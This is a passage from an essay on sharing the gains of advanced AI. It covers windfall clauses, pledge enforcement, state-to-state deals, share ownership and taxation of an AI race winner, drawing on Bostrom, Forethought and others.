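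Now suppose the winner must donate 68% of its gains to causes that both companies like, and that each company values a donated dollar at 70 cents. Losing is now much less bad, so the leader can be completely safe without the rival trying to overtake it. The leader also does better, because a certain win with 68% given away is worth about 0.8 to it, while a 40% chance of keeping everything was worth 0.4.

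All this depends on both companies expecting the donation while they are still choosing how careful to be. Their model can be extended to a winner that has promised nothing. If both companies think there is a one-in-four chance that the winner will donate 68%, they behave as if it were certain to donate 17%, and the leader's safety rises only from 40% to 46%. Even if the winner then turned out to be generous, it would already have taken a 54% risk of disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning, so doubts about sharing could be especially harmful in a close race for advanced AI.

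The model simplifies the race by assuming only one winner and a disaster that destroys everything for all competitors equally. A company that signed alone could also be worse off than its rivals. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs it, but a single refusal would keep it from taking effect for anyone. In a race between American and Chinese companies, that would give each government a way to block it.

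### Giving outsiders a claim

A government that relies on a winner's voluntary gifts has no grounds to complain if they stop. A pledge would give it those grounds, but once the race is over, a winner that signed could still keep the money, as one that didn't sign could. If fear, voters and the founders' values wouldn't make an uncommitted winner share, it isn't obvious why they would make a signatory pay. The United States, for example, broke its wartime promises to Britain on atomic energy once it no longer needed British help.

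Bova and colleagues reply to part of this objection. They find that companies rarely want to leave a Windfall Clause during the race, even after learning which of them is ahead, because the clause makes the race safer for them too. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it could win in complete safety without the clause. The clause would cost that leader money without making it any safer, and the same is true of a company that has already won.

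Still, a pledge changes the winner's choice, most simply by setting an amount. Britain and the United States argued for years over what "full and effective cooperation" meant, whereas a company that owed $174.62 billion and paid $20 billion would obviously be in breach. Employees, voters and other governments could then argue that the company should keep its word.

If the winner is a company, the distributor can also sue it. A court can order the company to pay and, if it refuses, let the distributor seize its bank accounts or buildings. The contract also gives directors who want to pay a better defence against shareholders who object.

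Breaking a promise can also raise the winner's chance of losing everything. By the break-even formula, a selfish winner with a $2 trillion profit would pay up to $61 billion if sharing cut that chance from 5% to 2%. Suppose that breaking a signed contract would give its government a good excuse to seize the company, raising the chance of losing everything without sharing from 5% to 11%. The winner would then pay up to about $184 billion, enough to cover the whole Windfall Clause payment.

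A pledge adds most when the winner is strong enough to be tempted to keep everything but weak enough for others to punish it. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break its pledge without putting itself in more danger, so it would share only as much as it wanted to.

A company can also make some of the payment before it wins. If it gave shares to an independent distributor now, the distributor would already own them when the gains arrived. Similarly, the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's model gave the poor something firmer than a promise of later payments.

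### How states might hold each other to a deal

No court can make a great power honor a deal to share resources. Forethought considers several other ways two great powers might enforce such a deal.

Two rival states could grow at the same pace and punish each other for small breaches. Suppose a state earns 50 a year under the deal. If it cheats, it gets 80 for one year, but its rival then retaliates and holds it to 20 a year. The state will keep the deal if it values next year at least half as much as this year. But if one year of cheating would bring a decisive advantage worth 100 every year, no threat of retaliation could deter it.

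Growing together therefore works only if no single act of cheating can be decisive and each side can see what the other is doing. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 met the first condition by limiting American and Soviet missile defences, so that both countries stayed vulnerable. Forethought warns that a country might be able to secretly build up the AI it needed for a decisive advantage.

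The two powers could also make a shorter agreement, covering only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years, and promise to negotiate again near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made countries more willing to sign. But whichever power was stronger when they renegotiated could demand better terms, so both might race to be stronger by then.

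Each country could also put its own AI systems in charge of enforcement. A system could retaliate in proportion to any breach, even if the country's leaders had lost the will to do so. It could also damage its own country's assets if that country broke the deal. The Soviet Union built a cruder version called Dead Hand, which could launch nuclear missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. The other side would have to inspect such systems closely to be sure they worked as promised. A faulty one might punish a country that had kept its word.

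Finally, the two countries could jointly build a neutral military force, and the AI systems to run it, to punish whichever of them broke the deal. In the past, a force that strong would have been worth capturing, but Forethought thinks AI systems might be harder to corrupt than human officers. The countries could also merge parts of their governments, as European Union members did with trade policy, until each depended too heavily on the other to break away. The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would be a step in this direction.

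Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. Political leaders may reject the methods that rely on AI because nobody has tested them, and the leaders would need to accept them before either side was clearly winning.

Paying a rival each year to stay out of the race runs into the commitment problem, because the leader can stop paying once the rival is too far behind to catch up. According to *The IAEA Solution*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sharing technology can work where payments fail. The rival gives up one dangerous kind of research and receives other discoveries in return. It keeps enough knowledge to start racing again if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a lasting reason to continue.

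The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of Atoms for Peace. When the stakes are high, this kind of bargain works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large, because a rival close behind would prefer to race and a leader far ahead has no need to share.

This arrangement comes closest to sharing without an earlier promise, since both sides have a reason to continue it each year. But it requires the leader to hand over technology, which a leader worried about its security would rather not do. It also ends once the rival can no longer catch up.

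### Shares and taxes

Outsiders can also have a claim on a winner that never promised them anything if they own shares in it. Under Bostrom's "open global investment" proposal, private companies would develop artificial general intelligence, people and governments anywhere could buy their shares, and the host government would set the safety rules. He thinks the present situation is already roughly like this, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought it closer. A shareholder in Brazil receives the same dividend per share as one in California, whether or not the company's founders care about Brazilians.

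Share ownership is very unequal, though. Bostrom estimates that its Gini coefficient worldwide is about 0.90 to 0.92. The coefficient is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If the United States nationalised AI and gave every American an equal stake, the coefficient for AI ownership would be about 0.96, because 95.8% of the world's people would own nothing.

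Private ownership is therefore slightly more equal by this measure, but the two arrangements help different people. An American with no savings would gain from nationalisation, while a poor farmer in Malawi would get nothing from either. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for people who can't afford them.

Buying stock in AI companies at the market price can be good insurance for a country, though it doesn't count as the companies sharing their gains. Suppose a country's investment fund puts $2 billion into each of five AI companies that are worth $1 trillion each. If one company wins and is worth $20 trillion while the other four become worthless, the fund's $10 billion turns into $40 billion. Few poor countries have $10 billion to invest, so this insurance is mostly for fairly rich countries.

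Rival powers could insure each other in the same way. Bostrom suggests that a single foreign country might own up to 20% of the leading company. If the United States and China each had a 20% claim on the other's gains in Forethought's example, the winner would keep 8,000 units and the loser would receive 2,000. Racing would then be worth 4,000 units to each country, not far short of the 5,000 under the deal. But if the winner had only a 50% chance of honoring its rival's claim, that value would fall to about 630.

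A large Chinese stake in an American company that won the AI race could be frozen or seized in a crisis, much as the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Bostrom proposes several ways to make seizure harder. The company could spread its data centres across many countries. It could also give digital keys to a group of foreign governments so that, for example, any two-thirds of them could shut the data centres down together. Rich and powerful Americans who owned shares would also have a reason to oppose confiscation.

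Bostrom also wants the American government to promise not to nationalise the company or force foreign shareholders to sell. This is also a pledge, so his model still relies on someone keeping a promise after the win. It may be easier to keep than a pledge to give money away, because governments have long been used to respecting property and many of their own citizens would lose if they stopped. But a winner with a decisive advantage could still ignore it.

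People can also lose their claims by selling them too early. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A few insiders became extremely rich as a result. Forethought suggests limiting how much of their future resources people can trade away, perhaps to 10%.

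Existing taxes give governments another claim on the profits. The US federal tax on company profits is 21%, so a company with a $2 trillion profit would owe $420 billion if it paid in full. That is more than twice what the Windfall Clause would collect, but all of it would go to the United States Treasury.

Other governments can tax what a winner sells to their people. India charges 18% on imported digital services, so it could collect $3.6 billion on $20 billion of AI sales. The company would probably bear much of the tax. If serving another customer costs it almost nothing, it will already charge the price that brings in the most money, and a percentage tax doesn't change which price that is.

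These taxes work only while the winner wants foreign customers and its own government tolerates the taxes. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A winner could also refuse to sell to a country that taxed it, and that country might need the AI more than the winner needed the sales.

### If people trust the winner to be generous

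In Forethought's example, both countries would still have a strong reason to make a deal even if they expected the winner to share anyway. If they were certain that the winner would leave the loser with 100 units, the surplus they could bargain over would fall from 9,800 units to about 8,010, by the same calculation as before.

Bostrom raises a similar question about his own proposal, since people might do very well without owning any shares in AI if it made everyone's wildest wishes affordable. But he thinks rivals may find this prospect too unrealistic to comfort them during the race, and would find shares they already own more reassuring. He also notes that states and philanthropists might behave differently after such a large change.

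Trust could matter more in domestic politics. A voter who believes that Anthropic's founders will give away 80% of their wealth may see less need for Sanders's plan to take half of the company's shares. A company could announce generous gifts partly to weaken support for such plans. There is no good evidence yet on whether these announcements have reduced support for taxing AI.

Voters who trusted the wrong winner would find out only after the win, when they might have less power to do anything about it. A generous winner would have lost little by signing a pledge, because it would have given the money anyway. Refusing to sign is therefore some evidence that a leader may not pay.

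A company can also have honest reasons not to sign. Investors may prefer a company that hasn't signed, and a contract fixes the terms before anyone knows what people will need. Forethought takes the second worry seriously because AI may help people understand the consequences of such deals much better a few years later. A founder who signs might also treat the promised amount as all she owes and give less than she would have given without a pledge.

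The leader could deal with most of these problems by signing a pledge to share a small part of the gains and deciding on the rest later. Anthropic, for example, could give some of the shares in its Public Benefit Fund to an independent distributor and keep control of the others.
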